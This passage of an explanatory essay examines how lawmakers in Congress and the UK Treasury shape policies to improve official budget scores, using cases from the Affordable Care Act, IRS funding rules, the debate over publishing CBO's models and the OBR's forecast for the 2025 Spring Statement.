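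The estimated gross cost of the new coverage stayed under $1 trillion as the bill changed. CBO (2009) put it at $848 billion for the Senate's draft of November 2009, and CBO (2010) put it at $940 billion for the version of 18 March 2010. The House leadership advertised the final version in *Four Key Points You Need To Know About The New CBO Score* as costing $938 billion and "fully paid for". These three scores don't prove that the drafters were aiming to stay under $1 trillion, but there is better evidence that Democratic leaders aimed for a deficit target. PBS NewsHour's *CBO* (2010) reported that they spent a week going back and forth with CBO until the estimate met their target for deficit reduction, while wavering members waited for the score.

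The last round of changes raised the estimated deficit reduction from $118 billion to $138 billion. Nearly all of the extra $20 billion came from student loan changes that leaders had added to the package. These changes were a real improvement by the test used for tuning, since the government could expect to save the money. But they had nothing to do with health care, and Congress could have passed them separately.

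The schedule did more to make the bill look inexpensive. The main subsidies started in 2014, so only $17 billion of the $940 billion fell in the first four years of the ten-year window, and $923 billion fell in the last six. By 2019 the annual cost was $216 billion. Governments did need some time to set up the new insurance markets, but the delay meant that the $940 billion total was far below the cost of a decade with the subsidies in effect throughout.

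Critics said that the bill reduced the deficit only because the estimate counted ten years of taxes and savings but six years of benefits. CBO's yearly figures partly support this. Of the $119 billion in deficit reduction that CBO projected from the health and revenue provisions, $55 billion came in the first four years. The last six years still contributed $64 billion, and CBO expected further reductions in the second decade.

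### CLASS

The Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) program, one part of the Act, has become the standard example of a program designed to get a good score. It was a voluntary public insurance scheme for long-term help with everyday tasks such as washing and eating. Members would pay premiums for five years before they could claim benefits of $50 to $100 a day, which would then last for life.

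Saldin describes how disability and aging groups designed CLASS, a long-term care insurance program, with staff of Senator Ted Kennedy. Earlier attempts to pass long-term care insurance had failed because of their cost, so the designers wanted a program that would need no outside money. They introduced CLASS in 2005, years before it became part of a larger bill. CBO estimated that the program would save about $70 billion by 2019, but the ten-year window for the estimate included ten years of premiums and only five years of benefits.

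The program could not charge higher premiums to people who were likely to need care, so those people would be the most eager to join. Premiums would then have to rise, which would drive healthier members away. Saldin argues that the five-year wait was a deliberate response to the scoring window, and points out that waiting periods in private long-term care insurance rarely exceed 100 days. A long wait also discourages people from joining a voluntary program only when they fall ill, so the designers may have had both reasons.

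As Saldin notes, CBO's own report warned Congress that the program would widen deficits by large and rising amounts, starting a few years after the window closed. Senator Judd Gregg, a Republican, and others secured a requirement that the program be shown to be financially sound over 75 years before it could start. This requirement did not change the score, but in practice it kept the program from starting. The administration announced in 2011 that it could not find a workable version, and Congress repealed CLASS at the beginning of 2013.

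Saldin attributes to CLASS $72 billion of an earlier total of $132 billion in savings for the Act, or more than half. CBO's *Cost Estimate for Pending Health Care Legislation* (2010) estimates that the final package would reduce the deficit by $143 billion, about half of it ($70 billion) from CLASS. Without CLASS, the package would still have scored as reducing the deficit by some $73 billion. Saldin calls CLASS politically essential to the bill, and a smaller estimated reduction might have lost some votes, but these figures alone do not show that the bill needed CLASS.

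### Keeping insurance premiums off the budget

The drafters also had to avoid a problem that had hurt President Clinton's health plan in the 1990s. As the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding CBO Health Cost Estimates* recounts, CBO had decided that Clinton's plan controlled private insurance so tightly that much of the health care system belonged in the federal budget. Premiums would then count as federal revenue and benefits as federal spending, so the plan would look like an enormous expansion of government even if it hardly changed the deficit.

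According to *When Do Regulations Turn Private Insurance into Government Insurance?* (2009), lawmakers took "great pains" to avoid a repeat. Congressional leaders asked CBO early on when it would treat private insurance as governmental, and CBO published its criteria in May 2009. In December it applied them to a proposal that insurers spend at least 90 per cent of premiums on health care or refund the difference. CBO's *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios*, dated 13 December, concluded that this rule, combined with the rest of the bill, would make insurance "an essentially governmental program". It added that private insurance would stay off the budget if the required minimum were no higher than 80 per cent for individuals and small groups and 85 per cent for large groups.

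Within a week the Senate's amendment set the minimums at 80 and 85 per cent. According to *How Has The Bill Changed?* (Appel, 2009), they had started at 75 and 80 per cent and then risen to 90 to make up for the loss of a government-run insurance plan. CBO's note is the most likely reason the Senate lowered them to exactly 80 and 85 per cent.

This is a very clear case of landing on a published threshold, but less clearly a case of tuning. The retreat from 90 per cent changed the policy, because insurers could keep more of each premium, and CBO had substantive reasons to think that a higher minimum would push some insurers out of the market. But the recorded size of government would have changed far out of proportion to the policy. CBO wrote that the ratios "fall along a continuum" and that a precise cut-off was hard to set.

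The economist Jonathan Gruber, who had helped to design the Act, later caused an uproar with a remark on the same subject. The New Republic's *Congress Relies on the "Stupidity of the American Voter" All the Time* quotes him as saying in 2013 that the bill "was written in a tortured way" so that CBO would not score the insurance mandate as taxes. *CBO Won't Hide Biden's Government Takeover of Health Care* (Kerpen, 2020), an opinion piece hostile to such reforms, takes the remark to concern whether compulsory premiums count as federal revenue. If so, Gruber was describing the boundary that CBO had drawn with its 80 and 85 per cent figures.

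### Doctors' pay and the baseline

The Act's score also depended on the drafters leaving out higher Medicare payments to doctors. An old formula required Medicare to cut doctors' pay by about 21 per cent in April 2010. Congress had been postponing such cuts for years, but the baseline had to include them. A separate bill would have raised the rates. At a member's request, CBO estimated that this bill and the health package together would add $59 billion to deficits over ten years.

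Whether that figure is fairer depends on the question. Congress would have faced the cost of paying doctors with or without health reform, so the cost isn't an effect of the reform. But it matters for judging whether Congress paid for its health policy as a whole.

The postponements also benefited from CBO's rule of scoring only what a bill contains. A postponement of about a year scored at roughly $18 billion, but ten years of postponements would have cost well over $200 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Budget Gimmicks Are Alive and Well in the Payroll Tax Cut*.

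### Savings from what would not have happened

A proposer can also claim savings by cancelling something expensive in the baseline that is unlikely to happen anyway. A recent example is a federal rule on the rebates that drug makers pay in Medicare. CBO expected the rule to raise Medicare spending, so the baseline included the cost. Congress repeatedly delayed the rule, which never took effect, and counted each delay as savings that could pay for other measures.

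War spending offered larger sums. By convention, CBO assumed that spending on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would grow with inflation, even while troops were coming home. A 2014 proposal to replace the formula for doctors' pay, at a cost of about $140 billion, would have offset that cost on paper by capping war spending at levels that reflected the withdrawal already under way. CBO pointed out that such savings might reflect decisions already made. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Congress approved $41 billion of disaster relief, and CBO's projections repeated it every year with inflation. Removing the repeats would have produced $302 billion of savings on paper. CRFB, which describes both cases, notes that lawmakers never used the Sandy savings.

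### Repealing the insurance mandate

The repeal of the insurance mandate in 2017 relied on a forecast that, without a penalty, fewer people would sign up for Medicaid or subsidised insurance and the government would spend less on both. Sponsors had known for years that this effect produced large savings in CBO's model. In 2013 CBO estimated that delaying the mandate by one year would save $35 billion, including $17 billion on Medicaid and about $9 billion on subsidies, as California Healthline's *CBO* reports. A 2014 House bill would have used a claimed $159 billion in savings from a five-year delay to pay for higher fees for doctors.

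In 2017 Republicans included repeal of the penalty for not having health insurance in their tax law, and the estimated savings made room for larger tax cuts. The estimate was disputed because nobody knew how many people had insurance only to avoid the penalty. If few did, most people would keep their insurance after the repeal and the government would save little.

Many Republicans wanted to abolish the mandate anyway, so the inclusion of that measure in the bill doesn't show that anyone exploited an error. But the optimizer's curse applies to any sponsor who picks the largest of dozens of estimated savings, even one who believes CBO's figure.

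### The 2025 tax law and the choice of baseline

Renewing the 2017 tax cuts was expensive by the usual method, because taxes went up in the baseline when the cuts expired. For the 2025 tax law, Republican senators instead measured the cost against "current policy", a baseline in which the cuts continue, so renewing them added nothing to the estimated cost.

This was a change of baseline rather than tuning, since the same bill scores very differently under each baseline. A Democratic administration had set a precedent with the American Taxpayer Relief Act of January 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Fiscal Cliff” and the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012* estimates that the law would add nearly $4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. The Obama administration compared the law's tax provisions with current policy and said that they would raise $618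 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Tax Provisions in the American Taxpayer Relief Act* (2013).

A current-policy baseline is defensible. CBO already assumes that certain spending programs and a few taxes will continue past their end dates, and anyone predicting the deficit would probably assume the same about popular tax cuts. The problem comes from switching between baselines. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and expires after five years, for a score of $500 billion under current law. Congress then renews it for ten years and measures the renewal against current policy, for a score of zero. The tax cut costs $1.5 trillion over fifteen years, but the two scores total only $500 billion. Had Congress used current policy from the start, the original tax cut would have scored at $1 trillion over ten years.

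Congress has changed the method in other ways. In 2000 the Budget Committees told CBO to follow the White House budget office's methods for defense and some other programs, which lowered estimated outlays by about $19 billion. In 2017 a senator suggested that the health department could score an amendment if CBO was too slow. CRFB calls this shopping for estimates and says it would be extraordinarily unusual for Congress to adopt an outside score.

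### When the rules hide a gain

The rules can also make a proposal look worse than CBO believes it is. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, $79.6 billion over ten years. The official score left out the $180.4 billion of extra revenue that CBO expected from better enforcement.

The reason is a scorekeeping rule called Guideline 14. It says that when a law provides direct spending for administration or program management, any resulting rise in revenue or fall in other spending does not count. Losses of revenue do count, as Arnon and Smetters, in *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?*, explain. Their figures for the 2022 law and for a 2023 proposal to take some of the money back show the result:

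| Change in IRS funding | CBO's estimate of revenue | Official effect on the deficit | Effect with revenue counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $79.6 billion (2022) | +$180.4 billion | +$79.6 billion | −$100.8 billion |
| Remove $25.0 billion (2023) | −$48.8 billion | +$23.8 billion | +$23.8 billion |

Cutting IRS funding and increasing it therefore both score as costs. In 2023 the House considered taking $14.3 billion from the IRS to pay for aid to Israel. CBO estimated that the cut would add $12.5 billion to the deficit. A later law restoring the money would have scored as adding another $14.3 billion. Together, the two laws would leave the agency's funding roughly unchanged but appear to cost $26.8 billion.

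Levy (2018) argues that the scorekeeping guidelines are a major reason why Congress underfunds programs that would more than pay for themselves, such as the policing of health care fraud. Sarin argues more broadly that the rules work against long-term investment even though the scorekeepers are neutral, because a ten-year window includes the cost of preschool but not the taxes that the children will pay as adults. Sarin worked on tax enforcement at the Treasury under President Biden and is not a disinterested source, but the IRS figures come from CBO itself.

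CBO says that Guideline 14 prevents uncertain savings from paying for definite spending, and the danger is real. President Trump's budget for 2019 claimed almost $140 billion in savings over ten years from reducing improper payments. A year earlier, CBO had credited a similar proposal with no savings because it contained so little detail. Without such a rule, a sponsor could add money for inspectors to any bill and argue for a generous estimate of what they would recover. The rule prevents this, but it also denies credit to proposals that deserve it.

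### Errors in the forecasts and errors in the rules

In most of these cases, the misleading numbers came from rules about which years, payments and assumptions count, not from CBO's forecasts. CBO's staff knew that CLASS would lose money later, and they published the IRS revenue in a note beside the official score. Drafters can exploit the rules with confidence because they know in advance that year eleven will not count. They seldom know which of CBO's forecasts will turn out to be wrong, or in which direction. The mandate is the main exception, and even there the error was only suspected.

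CBO's forecasts can be wrong, sometimes by a lot. Elmendorf (2014), in *Estimating the Budgetary Effects of the Affordable Care Act*, reports that CBO's estimate of what the Act's insurance coverage would cost in 2014–2019 had fallen by $100 billion since 2010. Total deficit reduction comes to more than $150 billion if this is added to the $124 billion originally estimated for the health and revenue provisions and the lost $70 billion from CLASS is subtracted. On those figures, the fall in estimated coverage costs more than offset the lost CLASS savings. Not all of the $100 billion was forecasting error, since court rulings and administrative decisions had also changed how the Act worked.

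CBO also overestimated the cost of the Medicare drug benefit. Cutler (2015), a health economist, suggests that CBO has reason to be cautious because little happens if a program costs less than forecast, but "CBO gets yelled at" if it costs more. Cutler supports this plausible guess with a few examples but no systematic test. If it is right, some of the tuning in health bills may offset CBO's tendency to overestimate costs.

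Comparing scores with outcomes would help settle the matter, but CBO can rarely do so. The drug benefit was a new program with its own accounts, so anyone could see what it cost. Most laws alter existing programs, and their true effect stays unknown because nobody can observe what a program such as Medicare would have spent without the change. Elmendorf gives this as the reason CBO could not redo the whole estimate for the Affordable Care Act after four years.

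Better rules would not remove the difficulty, because some of the existing rules protect against bad forecasts. A twenty-year window would have exposed CLASS, but it would also have made every score depend on guesses about the second decade. CBO considered that decade so uncertain that it gave the Affordable Care Act's effect only as a broad range around half a per cent of national income. CRFB prefers narrower changes. One would require a bill to pay for itself in the tenth year as well as over the whole decade, which would catch slow phase-ins. Another would exclude savings from provisions that significantly increase deficits later, which would rule out pension smoothing.

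### Whether scores still restrain Congress

In 1965, before Congress had a scorekeeper, President Lyndon Johnson deliberately understated the cost of Medicare while pushing it through, and disparaged the whole idea of cost estimates, as Saldin recounts. The present system seems harder to manipulate, although Saldin thinks it is just as vulnerable. The sponsors of the Affordable Care Act had to do much more than Johnson did. In CBO's estimate of 18 March 2010, they set $913 billion of new revenue and other savings against a net coverage cost of $794 billion. CLASS supplied only about 8 per cent of the $913 billion. Much of the rest came from taxes and Medicare cuts that made enemies, and the sponsors probably would not have included so many of them without a score to meet.

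The yearly postponements of cuts to doctors' pay are further evidence of restraint. Congress could have added their cost to the deficit, but by CRFB's count it paid for them 98 per cent of the time. However, that figure relies on scores to show that the postponements were paid for, and at least some of the savings came from timing tricks. Congress was also less restrained when it debated a permanent solution in 2015. The bill left $140 billion of its first-decade cost unpaid, and because its sponsors had chosen savings that grew more slowly than the costs, the gap would exceed $500 billion over two decades.

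## The dispute over publishing the Congressional Budget Office's models

Drafters in Congress learn about CBO's models mainly by asking how a draft would score. Since 2017, some members have wanted a law requiring CBO to publish the models so that anyone could rerun an estimate. The dispute has mostly been about accuracy, cost and authority, but publication would also affect who can adjust a bill to improve its score, and how quickly.

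### What the Show Your Work Act would require

Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the current version of the *CBO Show Your Work Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2025 with 32 cosponsors. The bill would require the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to post every model and data preparation routine it uses to estimate the effects of legislation, along with every update. For each cost estimate, CBO would also have to post the data, programs, assumptions and calculations in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the result.

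Where the law forbids CBO to disclose data, CBO would instead list the variables and, as far as the law allows, give their averages, standard deviations and correlations. It would also name the statute that forbids disclosure and say whom to ask for access. An outsider could use these figures to build an artificial dataset and check that the code runs, but probably couldn't reproduce CBO's exact score.

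The bill sets no deadline for posting the material behind an estimate, so the material could appear after the vote. It also leaves out the Joint Committee on Taxation, so the models behind the official tax estimates would stay closed.

Members of Congress have introduced the *CBO Show Your Work Act* regularly since 2017, according to *A Good Start*, an essay in a 2026 newsletter series that favors publication. No version has become law. In May 2026, congress.wiki's page for the current version still showed no progress since the day Davidson introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

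### What CBO has released

CBO has published more code without waiting for a law. In the summer of 2025 it had six public repositories, each holding the files for one project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. At a hearing that November, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, blamed the slow pace on scoring that year's tax law and promised to publish more. *A Good Start* counted 24 repositories in the spring of 2026, and CBO (2026) counted 25 in April.

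The new code includes ten models, all released between 17 and 24 February. They cover subjects such as tariffs, Social Security's trust funds, sales of oil from the national reserve and delays in repairing Navy ships. Some of the other repositories only clean data or check the accuracy of old projections. One of the ten models could directly help drafters, because it estimates the cost of temporary increases in Medicare's payments to doctors, which Congress has passed many times.

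CBO's list for 2026 also includes a model that forecasts premiums for its health insurance simulation, but not the simulation itself. The omission matters because the simulation predicts who will buy insurance, and the disputed savings from repealing the insurance mandate depended on such predictions. *A Good Start* credits CBO with real progress but objects that nobody outside the agency can yet trace an estimate from these separate parts to a final score.

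The same essay calls JCT "a black box" that has not followed CBO's lead. JCT does publish descriptions of its economic modeling, as one set of CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2018) notes. Readers can learn from these descriptions what a model considers, but they can't use them to rerun an estimate.

### Why CBO keeps some models private

Many of CBO's models use tax records, health records or business data that the law protects. Publishing a model without its data can still reveal confidential inputs, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), because users could work them out by combining the model with published projections. Suppose a model multiplies a drug's sales by a secret rebate rate. If CBO published the formula and projected $30 million of rebates on $200 million of sales, anyone could calculate that the rate was 15 per cent.

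CBO's other main reason is lack of time. Its then director told senators that "being transparent has costs" (Hall 2018, *Transparency at CBO*). The agency has about 270 staff, updates its models often and receives more requests than it can handle. CBO said in another set of *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2018) that Congress usually moves too fast for it to document an estimate in detail. It also worried that officials at other agencies, who share information informally, might be reluctant to do so if CBO had to make it public.

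The February releases suggest that lack of time was a real but surmountable obstacle. CBO posted ten models in eight days once the tax law was finished, although its staff may have spent months preparing them. Posting a model is also easier than documenting every score that uses it, which is what the Act would require.

None of these documents gives tuning as a reason for keeping models private, although it is an obvious objection to publishing them and also arises with the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests. CBO even says that one purpose of its confidential early estimates is to help members "evaluate and revise proposals."

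Former directors have defended CBO's openness but have not agreed on how much further it should go. In a letter reported in Roll Call's *Former CBO Directors Confront Assaults on Agency* (2017), several of them said that CBO already released extensive descriptions of its work. Alice Rivlin, the first director, wanted CBO to be as transparent as possible. But she testified at the House Budget Committee hearing *CBO Oversight* (2018) that documenting methods so that others could reproduce them took time away from the next estimates, so more transparency would require more staff.

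Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who became CBO's director in 2003, opposed publishing the data and models behind scores. *Oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (Holtz-Eakin, 2018) argues that a score is mainly a judgment, which models only inform. At the hearing he gave the example of a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. CBO had to estimate its cost without knowing where an attack might happen or what weapon the attackers would use, and no model existed for that. He wanted CBO to explain its judgments more fully in the "Basis of Estimate" section of each score instead.

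If he is right, publishing code would do less good than its supporters hope, but also less harm. An outsider couldn't fully check a score that rests on an analyst's judgment, and a drafter couldn't predict it from the code. The role of judgment probably varies a lot from score to score. In 2018 CBO said that an interactive version of one spending model would help researchers replicate the methods behind roughly 40 per cent of its formal cost estimates, so those estimates must be fairly mechanical.

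### Replication and the correction of errors

The best-known case for opening the models is an essay in *National Affairs* by Matt Jensen, who directed the Open Source Policy Center at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Megan McArdle summarizes it in a 2018 Bloomberg View column. Jensen argues that CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation have privileged access to government data, but their small staffs can analyse only so many proposals, and outsiders can't check their work in time to matter. If the two bodies shared their models, he argues, other economists could analyse more and catch mistakes sooner.

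Other researchers do use published code. In a question to CBO in 2026, Representative Lloyd Smucker noted that the Yale Budget Lab had taken CBO's model of taxes on capital and built an open model that simulates how policy changes would affect revenue and tax burdens. This example supports Jensen's point about the bottleneck more than his point about errors, because building on a model is different from finding a fault in it.

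Rerunning a model can reveal a coding mistake or an odd assumption, but it can't show whether people will behave as the model predicts. For example, after the Inflation Reduction Act gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) more money, CBO expected the enforcement funding to bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde pointed to a government figure of $1.3 billion and called the estimate a serious error. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came only from certain initiatives and that the IRS hadn't tracked all the revenue from the new money. CBO had already lowered its projections, partly because the IRS was slow to hire auditors. Publishing the model would not have settled this argument, because it would not have supplied the missing data on revenue.

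The insurance mandate is a better example for Jensen. McArdle thinks CBO overestimated the mandate's effect for most of a decade and was slow to adjust when fewer people signed up than it expected. If outside economists had had access to the model, they might have found the faulty assumption earlier, but they would still have needed the enrollment figures to know that something was wrong.

### Rival versions of the same model

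McArdle accepts that the benefits Jensen describes are real but argues that Congress respects CBO scores partly because secrecy prevents anyone from picking them apart. In its early years, CBO estimated that a health bill from Senator Ted Kennedy would cost about $185 billion over five years, roughly three times his office's figure, and the estimate helped stop the bill. If the models were open, she expects that a dozen think tanks would attack the assumptions behind every score and publish their own versions, and politicians would choose whichever suited them.

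McArdle worries that publishing CBO's models would let proposers leave a bill unchanged and shop for a favorable model. She doesn't argue that it would lead them to tune more bills to CBO's models, although she had earlier criticized the Affordable Care Act's drafters for gaming CBO's scores. She also allows that CBO was under so much attack by 2018 that opening its models might do little harm, and she doesn't go as far as opposing publication.

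Even if publishing the models led to rival estimates, Congress would still use the official one to enforce its budget rules. Keeping the models secret also hasn't prevented politicians from choosing a convenient method. Senate Republicans switched to a more favorable baseline in 2025, which didn't require access to the models' code.

Still, an open model would make some rival estimates more persuasive. A bill's sponsor could assume slightly faster economic growth, rerun the model and announce that "CBO's own model" showed the bill would pay for itself. Critics could rerun it and show which number the sponsor had changed, but their explanation might get less attention than the announcement.

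Some economists would welcome more disagreement. Kling (2017), in *The Congressional Budget Office and the Demand for Pseudoscience*, complains that politicians and journalists treat uncertain forecasts as facts. He wants CBO to show how a bill's cost varies under different assumptions and leave outside economists to argue over its wider effects, such as how many jobs it would create, but he doesn't call for open models. Kling sees the authority that McArdle wants to protect as part of the problem, since it encourages Congress to trust a single number too much.

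Open tax models such as Tax-Calculator and PolicyEngine already give Congress rival estimates, and anyone can use them to project how a change in federal taxes would affect revenue and households. Neither produces the official score, so a sponsor gains little by tuning a bill to them directly. But a drafter could practice on an open model, running thousands of versions and sending only the most promising few to the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). This would work only to the extent that the open model and JCT's model have the same errors. Where their errors differ, open models could serve as a check, because a provision that looks cheap in JCT's model but expensive in several open ones would deserve a closer look.

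### Whether publication would make tuning easier

Supporters of publication say that congressional staff already tune bills by repeatedly making small changes and asking for new estimates until the score improves. They argue that secrecy slows this down and wastes the scorekeepers' time but doesn't prevent it.

CBO's own account largely supports them. The agency produced 740 formal estimates in 2017 and many more informal ones. CBO says its early estimates sometimes cover a range of options or arrive in real time as a proposal changes. It is less clear that publishing the models would save CBO time, as some supporters hope, because drafters would still need the official estimate.

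Slow scoring offers some protection, and a simple calculation suggests how much. Suppose a drafter can reword a bill in ways that don't change its true cost but move its score at random, with a standard deviation of $1 billion. If CBO will score five versions, the lowest score will on average be about $1.2 billion below the typical one. Running 10,000 versions on a published model, 2,000 times as many, would roughly triple that gap to about $3.9 billion.

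Reading the code could be worth much more than running it, because the drafter could then combine several provisions that the model misjudges.

The present arrangement also favors some members. Holtz-Eakin told the committee that members whose committees are working on a bill have good access to CBO, while others have a harder time getting it. CBO keeps its early estimates of unpublished drafts confidential, so a bill's opponents can't see which versions the sponsors tried and dropped. Publishing the models would therefore give the most new information to those who now have the least, including critics with a reason to expose a provision tuned to the models.

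Critics would have to find a flaw in the model, explain it and persuade CBO to correct the score before the vote, while a sponsor who had found the same flaw would only have to keep quiet until then. When leaders push a large bill through in a week or two, the correction will probably come too late. Publication could thus lead to more tuning of individual bills even if each flaw survives for less time.

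Publishing the models may have only a modest effect either way, because most of the clear cases of legislators tuning bills to get better cost estimates have exploited budget rules that are already public.

Technology may weaken the protection that slow estimates provide, whatever happens to the Act. Two representatives asked CBO whether it had considered an artificial intelligence platform, trained on the agency's data and models, that would give congressional offices informal estimates. CBO said it had not yet done so, citing skills, money and the risk of leaking confidential data as obstacles, but offered to draw up a plan if Congress wanted one. It also asked whether such a platform should be open to the public. If only Congress could use it, drafters could make almost unlimited attempts at a better score, and outside critics could not repeat them.

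An independent audit could provide some scrutiny without giving drafters a copy of the models. Auditors with the right permissions could examine both the code and the protected data. According to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025), Swagel agreed to the idea when the committee's chairman proposed it at the November 2025 hearing, but cautioned that "the details will matter." An audit every few years could find lasting faults in a model, but it would come too late to catch a provision written the week before a vote to exploit such a fault.

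## Britain's fiscal rules and the official forecast

Britain's most closely watched score covers the government's finances as a whole, unlike the scores that can decide the fate of single bills in Congress. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, sets rules for borrowing and debt. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, forecasts whether the government will keep them. The Treasury is therefore the proposer and the OBR is the scorekeeper. The government has no rival forecast of its own. Only Belgium and the Netherlands share this arrangement, according to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Treasury Committee. The Chancellor can also choose the threshold, which the sponsor of an American bill cannot do.

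### What headroom measures

The main rule applies to the current budget, which is revenue minus day-to-day spending. Day-to-day spending includes benefits, public sector wages and debt interest, but not investment. Under the rule introduced in October 2024, the current budget has to be in surplus in 2029–30 (British financial years run from April to March). Headroom is the margin by which the forecast meets the rule:

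headroom = forecast revenue − forecast day-to-day spending, both in the target year.

Headroom is a small difference between two very large numbers. Revenue and spending will each be about £1.5 trillion by the end of the decade, so overestimating revenue by 1 per cent overstates headroom by about £15 billion. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (March 2025) reports that, over the previous ten forecasts, the OBR had changed its estimate of borrowing in the final year by an average of £19.4 billion each time, before counting any new policies.

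### Costing a budget in rounds

The OBR begins with a "pre-measures" forecast, which leaves out the policies the Chancellor is about to announce. Meanwhile, the Treasury sends it a draft list of those policies. The OBR's *You scrutinise policy costings what does this entail* explains that the Treasury supplies a note on each policy, describing it and estimating how much it will raise or cost each year. OBR staff question the estimate and suggest changes until they can endorse it as "reasonable and central". The first estimate therefore comes from the government proposing the policy, whereas CBO makes its own estimates.

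Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, described the next stage to MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025). The OBR normally runs three pre-measures rounds, then two that include the new policies. After the first round with the new policies, the Treasury can see the estimated fiscal effect of its whole package and revise it. Hughes said it sometimes does so because ministers "do not like the look of the fiscal bottom line".

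Two rounds give the Treasury far fewer attempts than a drafter in Congress might get, but it doesn't need many. It employs economists who know the OBR's methods, and the OBR publishes sensitivities, such as how much a rise in interest rates adds to the deficit. Once the Treasury knows the size of the shortfall, it can do most of the remaining work by adding up figures.

A government can also keep an awkward policy out of the forecast by leaving it vague, because the OBR will not cost a policy until it has enough detail. Hughes told the MPs that the OBR had sometimes seen this used as a strategy. One of them asked why the March 2025 forecast included the benefits of planning reform but not the costs of new employment rights. Hughes replied that ministers had settled the planning rules in December, while the employment bill was still changing. The OBR has since assessed the employment law and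 expects it to do some economic harm. It found no clear evidence that the harm was large enough to change the forecast, so the delay doesn't seem to have hidden a large cost in this case.

### The Spring Statement of March 2025

In October 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, left headroom of £9.9 billion, about a third of the average since 2010. By March 2025, higher interest rates and inflation had added £10.1 billion to forecast debt interest in 2029–30, and the surplus had become a deficit. New policies then closed the gap, according to the OBR's figures.

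| | Current budget in 2029–30 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 forecast | £9.9 billion surplus |
| March 2025 forecast, before new policies | £4.1 billion deficit |
| Welfare measures | +£4.8 billion |
| Lower day-to-day spending by departments | +£3.6 billion |
| Tax measures | +£2.2 billion |
| Indirect effects, mainly from planning reform | +£3.4 billion |
| March 2025 forecast, after new policies | £9.9 billion surplus |

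Reeves received the OBR's first estimate of the public finances on 4 February and the second on 19 February. The Treasury sent the OBR an initial package of measures on 5 March and got a rough estimate of its effects on 10 March. It received a near-final forecast on 18 March and sent its last decisions the next day.

The largest welfare saving came from personal independence payment (PIP), a benefit that helps disabled people with extra living costs. Assessors award points for difficulty with everyday tasks, and claimants needed eight points in total to get the daily living part of the benefit. The new policy would also require at least four points for a single task. The OBR estimated that, if nobody changed their behavior, 1.5 million fewer people would receive this part of PIP in 2029–30 and the government would save £7.9 billion.

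The OBR expected behavior to change a great deal because the daily living payment was worth at least £3,800 a year and the assessments depended heavily on judgment and on what claimants reported. It also expected more people to appeal or reapply. It therefore lowered its estimates to 800,000 people losing the payment and a saving of £3.9 billion. In effect, it expected scores on the benefit's points system to change once a threshold of four points mattered. This need not involve dishonesty, since some claimants would have had no earlier reason to document their worst difficulty fully.

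The package also froze or cut a health-related addition to universal credit, the main means-tested benefit. But the government also raised the basic rate of universal credit and cancelled an earlier reform that would have saved £1.6 billion. According to City AM's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), Reeves added a further £500 million of benefit cuts at the last minute because the OBR had found that the original ones would save less than planned. The OBR doesn't give that figure, but it records that the government changed the details of two welfare measures after the deadline for certifying costings. The OBR had no time to check the changes, so it used the government's estimates.

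Headroom then came out at £9.9 billion again, to the nearest £0.1 billion. If Reeves had only wanted to restore roughly the old margin, and any figure from £8 billion to £12 billion was equally likely, the chance of hitting £9.9 billion would have been about one in 40. The match and the late changes strongly suggest that the Treasury was aiming for the earlier figure, though no official document describes it as a target. If so, this differed from ordinary bunching because the pass mark was zero, and the Treasury seems to have aimed instead for a number that mattered mainly because Reeves had announced it before.

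### How much of the £14 billion was tuning

A government can aim for a number without tuning. Much of the package would have saved money if the government had carried it out, but some parts improved the score more than they improved the public finances.

Government policies improved the current budget balance by £14.0 billion in 2029–30 but reduced total borrowing by only £9.7 billion. Most of the difference is extra investment, which the rule excludes. The government was cutting overseas aid to pay for more defence spending. Much of the defence increase was for equipment and other investment, while more of the aid budget is day-to-day spending. The switch therefore left borrowing almost unchanged but improved the current budget by £2.6 billion. Ministers had military reasons for the switch, so the gain in headroom may have been only a side effect.

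The timing also favored the target year. The policies improved the current budget by £0.4 billion in 2025–26, £1.8 billion in 2026–27, £5.7 billion in 2027–28 and the full £14.0 billion in 2029–30. *Not as safe as houses* (2025), a presentation by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, put "restoring current budget balance" alongside £50 billion of additional borrowing over five years. The OBR says this delay is fairly typical of British budgets that reduce borrowing, and that the dates at which fiscal rules apply are one of several likely reasons. Benefit changes also take time to introduce, and sudden cuts can hurt a weak economy.

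Reeves could announce a cut of £3.6 billion in departments' day-to-day spending without saying which services would shrink, because no department yet had a detailed budget for 2029–30.

The £3.4 billion from indirect effects depended mostly on a forecast that looser planning rules would lead to 170,000 more homes in five years and a slightly larger economy. The Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) presents this as growth that "helps to secure the public finances". The planning reforms are hard to call tuning, since the government also wanted more housing for its own sake. The OBR has since cut its forecast for new homes by 190,000, which it attributes to weak demand, building costs and other regulations. It has not changed its estimate of the planning reforms' contribution.

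The government lost most of the welfare savings when it reversed the majority of the reforms, after a rebellion by its own MPs had put the PIP changes on hold, as City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reports. In October 2026 the OBR was still waiting for a government review of PIP to make its final recommendations. The full saving had counted towards headroom before MPs had voted on it, and the OBR had warned in March that governments had reshaped or reversed a similar package from 2015. The reversal doesn't show that Reeves never meant to make the cuts.

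### Fuel duty

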